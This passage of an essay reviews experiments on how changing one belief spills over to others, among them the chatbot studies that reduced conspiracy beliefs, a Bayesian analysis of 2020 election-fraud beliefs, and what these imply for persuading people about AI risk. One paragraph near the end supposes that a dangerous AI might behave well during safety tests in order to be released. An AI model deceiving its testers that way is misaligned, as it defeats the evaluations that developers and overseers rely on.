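Inference from one policy to the other seems the least likely explanation, because a voter who comes to support legal protection for transgender people has not learned anything new about gay people. The conversation could have changed both opinions directly, since a reason for supporting the first policy, such as that nobody should lose a job for being different, supports the second just as well. This would count as leakage if we wanted to know how one opinion affects the other. The conversation could also have made voters feel more warmly towards minorities in general. To separate these explanations, researchers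 could ask about immigrants or people with disabilities. Views of these groups should improve if voters had become warmer towards minorities in general, but not if they had only been persuaded by reasons specific to gender and sexuality.

Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of people in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*. One copy of Llama-3.1-8B played characters based on respondents to an American survey, while another copy tried to make a belief important to the character more extreme. Responses about a related belief moved together with the targeted one, while responses about an unrelated, unimportant belief stayed low and fairly stable. Some of the related beliefs were almost paraphrases of the targeted ones. For example, one character believed that satisfying jobs make a big difference to well-being, and the related belief was that meaningful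 work is essential for mental health and happiness. The related belief also fitted something important to the character from the start, whereas the unrelated one was unimportant by design. The comparison was therefore uneven, and we can learn little from the experiment about how people update their beliefs.

### Conspiracy theories that nobody mentioned

The most striking spillovers come from conversations with a chatbot. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A chatbot using OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory in a three-round conversation that lasted about eight minutes on average. The control group talked to the chatbot about something else, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

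In the first study, which had 774 participants, the conversations lowered belief in the chosen theory by 16.8 points on a 0-to-100 scale, relative to the control group. A second study found a difference of 12.3 points. The first study also measured belief in 15 well-known conspiracy theories, excluding any that a participant had discussed. Average belief in these fell by 3.05 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.64 in the control group, a difference of 4.7 points or 0.21 SD. The spillover ratio is therefore about 0.28 in points, but about 0.18 in standard deviations because people's belief in their chosen theories varied less.

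The drop was larger for theories that participants had believed before the conversation, at 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 points in the control group. Some of this drop would have happened anyway, because people who give an unusually high rating once tend to give a lower one the next time. The difference between the groups was 6.1 points at first and 5.3 points two months later, so a passing mood is an unlikely explanation for it.

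These figures come from the original article, about which the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern in 2026 (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). Costello and colleagues had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. They told the journal that the corrected results had the same direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Their corrected data, released in September 2026, include 748 people in the first study, and the updated abstract still reports lower belief in unrelated conspiracies. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments.

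Inference could explain some of the spillover. A person who stops believing that officials stole an election has one fewer example of officials carrying out a huge secret plot, and might reasonably find other plots less likely. But a spillover ratio of 0.28 would require strong connections between the theories. One of the 15 theories is that British government agencies help distribute illegal drugs to ethnic minorities. If we treat the ratings as probabilities, a typical believer would have to think this 28 percentage points more likely if officials stole an American election than if they did not. Some people may connect some pairs of theories this strongly, but it is a lot to assume that the average connection across all 15 is this strong.

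A better explanation may be that people learned a general lesson about evidence. Costello and colleagues found that the chatbot mainly offered facts and ordinary explanations while encouraging critical thinking. A person who has seen good answers to her best evidence may judge other conspiracy theories more carefully. The lesson counts as leakage if the chatbot gave reasons that apply to many theories, such as how hard it is for thousands of people to keep a secret, and as a change in disposition if the participant became more cautious in general.

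*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, a later study of the same kind of chatbot, fits this explanation. People who believed a conspiracy theory about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, in July 2024, believed it less after talking to the chatbot. Two months later, after a second attempt, they were half as likely as the control participants to believe conspiracy theories about that event. The chatbot could not have given them facts about the second attempt because it had not happened yet. Linguistic analyses suggested that the chatbot had worked by encouraging critical thinking and caution, as well as by correcting facts. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that it also acknowledged when there was too little evidence for a conclusion, a caution that applies equally to later events.

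Robbie Sutton, a psychologist who studies conspiracy theories, disagrees that the original results cast doubt on explanations of conspiracy belief based on psychological needs. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, he argues that the longings that led people to conspiracy theories remain, and he compares the theories to junk food that leaves people hungry. He may be right about the longings, since most participants still believed their chosen theory afterwards. But the conversations changed more than belief in that theory, since belief in other conspiracy theories also fell.

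In their first study, Costello and colleagues also asked participants about three conspiracies that really happened, including the CIA's MK Ultra experiments. The answers could help show what participants learned. If belief in the real conspiracies fell as much as belief in the false ones, participants probably became more suspicious of all conspiracy claims. If only belief in the false ones fell, they probably became better at judging evidence.

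An experiment on AI risk could easily produce the same kind of spillover. Suppose a chatbot persuades people that advanced AI is decades away by finding flaws in the forecasts they trust. They might become less worried about alignment because they have learned to doubt speculative arguments, even if they see no connection between timelines and alignment. Asking about other speculative forecasts, such as when people will live on Mars, would help detect this.

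### Rational reactions to an election result

An experiment on the 2020 American presidential election compared how people's beliefs about fraud changed with the changes their other beliefs implied. According to the Neuroscience News article *The Key to Debunking False Beliefs Is by Addressing Underlying Belief Systems*, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer, Matt Jones and Tor Wager surveyed 1,642 Americans on 4 November 2020, while six important states were still counting votes. Participants estimated who would win the true vote and how likely fraud was to affect the outcome. A random half then saw a map showing a win for Joe Biden, and the rest saw one showing a win for Donald Trump. The researchers asked everyone to imagine that the result they saw was real and estimate the likelihood of fraud again.

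People became more confident that there had been fraud when their candidate lost and less confident when he won. The stronger their preference for the candidate, the larger the change. A Bayesian model with no information about whom people wanted to win could predict these changes from three of their beliefs: who would win the true vote, how common fraud was, and which side benefited from it. It predicted the changes better than models of wishful thinking did, and better than models that left out some of the three beliefs.

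An example shows how this works. Suppose a woman gives Trump an 80% chance of winning the true vote. She thinks there is a 20% chance that fraud decides the election, whoever wins the true vote, and that such fraud would favour Biden nine times out of ten. She can then expect a Biden victory in two ways:

- without decisive fraud, because he wins the true vote: 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%
- through fraud in his favour: 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%

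If Biden wins, the probability that fraud decided the election is therefore 18/34, or 53%. If Trump wins, it is 3% by the same reasoning. A Biden supporter with the opposite expectations would arrive at 3% if Biden wins and 53% if Trump wins. Neither person would need wishful thinking to reach these estimates.

Her belief in fraud also limits how much a Biden victory would change her belief about the true vote. She would still give Trump a 42% chance of having really won, compared with 7% if she had started with only a 2% chance of decisive fraud. About a third of the actual participants attributed a hypothetical loss almost entirely to fraud.

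This study gives the best evidence in this section that people can update several connected beliefs together. The maps contained no arguments about fraud, so leakage is not much of a concern, and general gloominess would not explain why the model's predictions were accurate. But the researchers randomised only the result on the map. They measured people's starting beliefs, and some participants may have expected their candidate to win because they wanted him to. The model would also fit people who started with wishful beliefs and then updated rationally.

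The connection between the beliefs was also obvious to participants, since an election result bears on who won the vote and whether anyone cheated. Like Wyer's experiment with the invented gene, the study shows that people can reason about connected beliefs when the task presents them together. It is weaker evidence about whether people look for connections on their own.

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues suggest that changing beliefs about fraud may require targeting several beliefs at once. Consistent with this, *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports that a large amount of balanced factual information increased Republicans' confidence in American elections generally and their belief that the 2020 and 2024 elections were free of widespread fraud. Because the information covered so much, we cannot treat the change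 in any one of these beliefs as a spillover from another.

One belief about AI can similarly weaken the effect of evidence on another. Someone might think that a dangerous AI system would behave well during safety tests so that its developers would release it. If she then reads that a new system passed every test, she could conclude either that it is safe or that it is deceiving its testers. The more likely she thought deception was beforehand, the less the news should reassure her. An essay about good test results might therefore change her beliefs about the tests but barely change her estimate of how hard alignment is, even if she reasons correctly.

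### How much carries over to AI risk

A shared value connects many political attitudes. A person may oppose Amtrak's subsidies and support a flat tax because she wants a smaller government, but neither opinion is a reason for the other. Many of the cruxes, by contrast, are premises of one argument about catastrophe, so changing one should usually change a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Coppock and Green's near-zero spillovers therefore don't imply that changing a crux will leave that estimate unchanged. The inequality experiment is a closer comparison, because it changed a factual belief that many people would treat as a reason for an overall judgement. Its estimated spillover was modest and uncertain.

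Spillovers from one crux to another differ because they require a further premise. To infer from short timelines that alignment is difficult, a reader needs a premise such as that alignment research takes decades. Keskintürk's participants similarly needed some idea of how inequality and social mobility affect each other to get from a belief about the first to a belief about the second. A sentence telling them that the two might be linked was not enough to produce a detectable change. His result is therefore more relevant to spillovers between cruxes than to spillovers from a crux to the catastrophe estimate.

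Beliefs about alignment difficulty and power-seeking are more like attitudes toward transgender and gay rights, because a single reason, instrumental convergence, can support both beliefs. An essay arguing against instrumental convergence could change both at once, as the canvassers' conversations may have changed both attitudes.

Most Americans have had years to learn which political opinions go together, and party loyalty may discourage them from changing their minds. Many have thought much less about AI alignment, so an essay might change their beliefs about it more easily, but they are less likely to know what those beliefs imply.

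People who have argued about AI risk for years are probably more like the elite sample, and forums where they publish probabilities make contradictions easier to find. A reader who says that advanced AI is close, that alignment will probably fail and that the chance of catastrophe is 1% can expect someone to ask how she reached that figure. If Coppock and Green are right about elites, that question could change her estimate more than the essay that changed her timelines.
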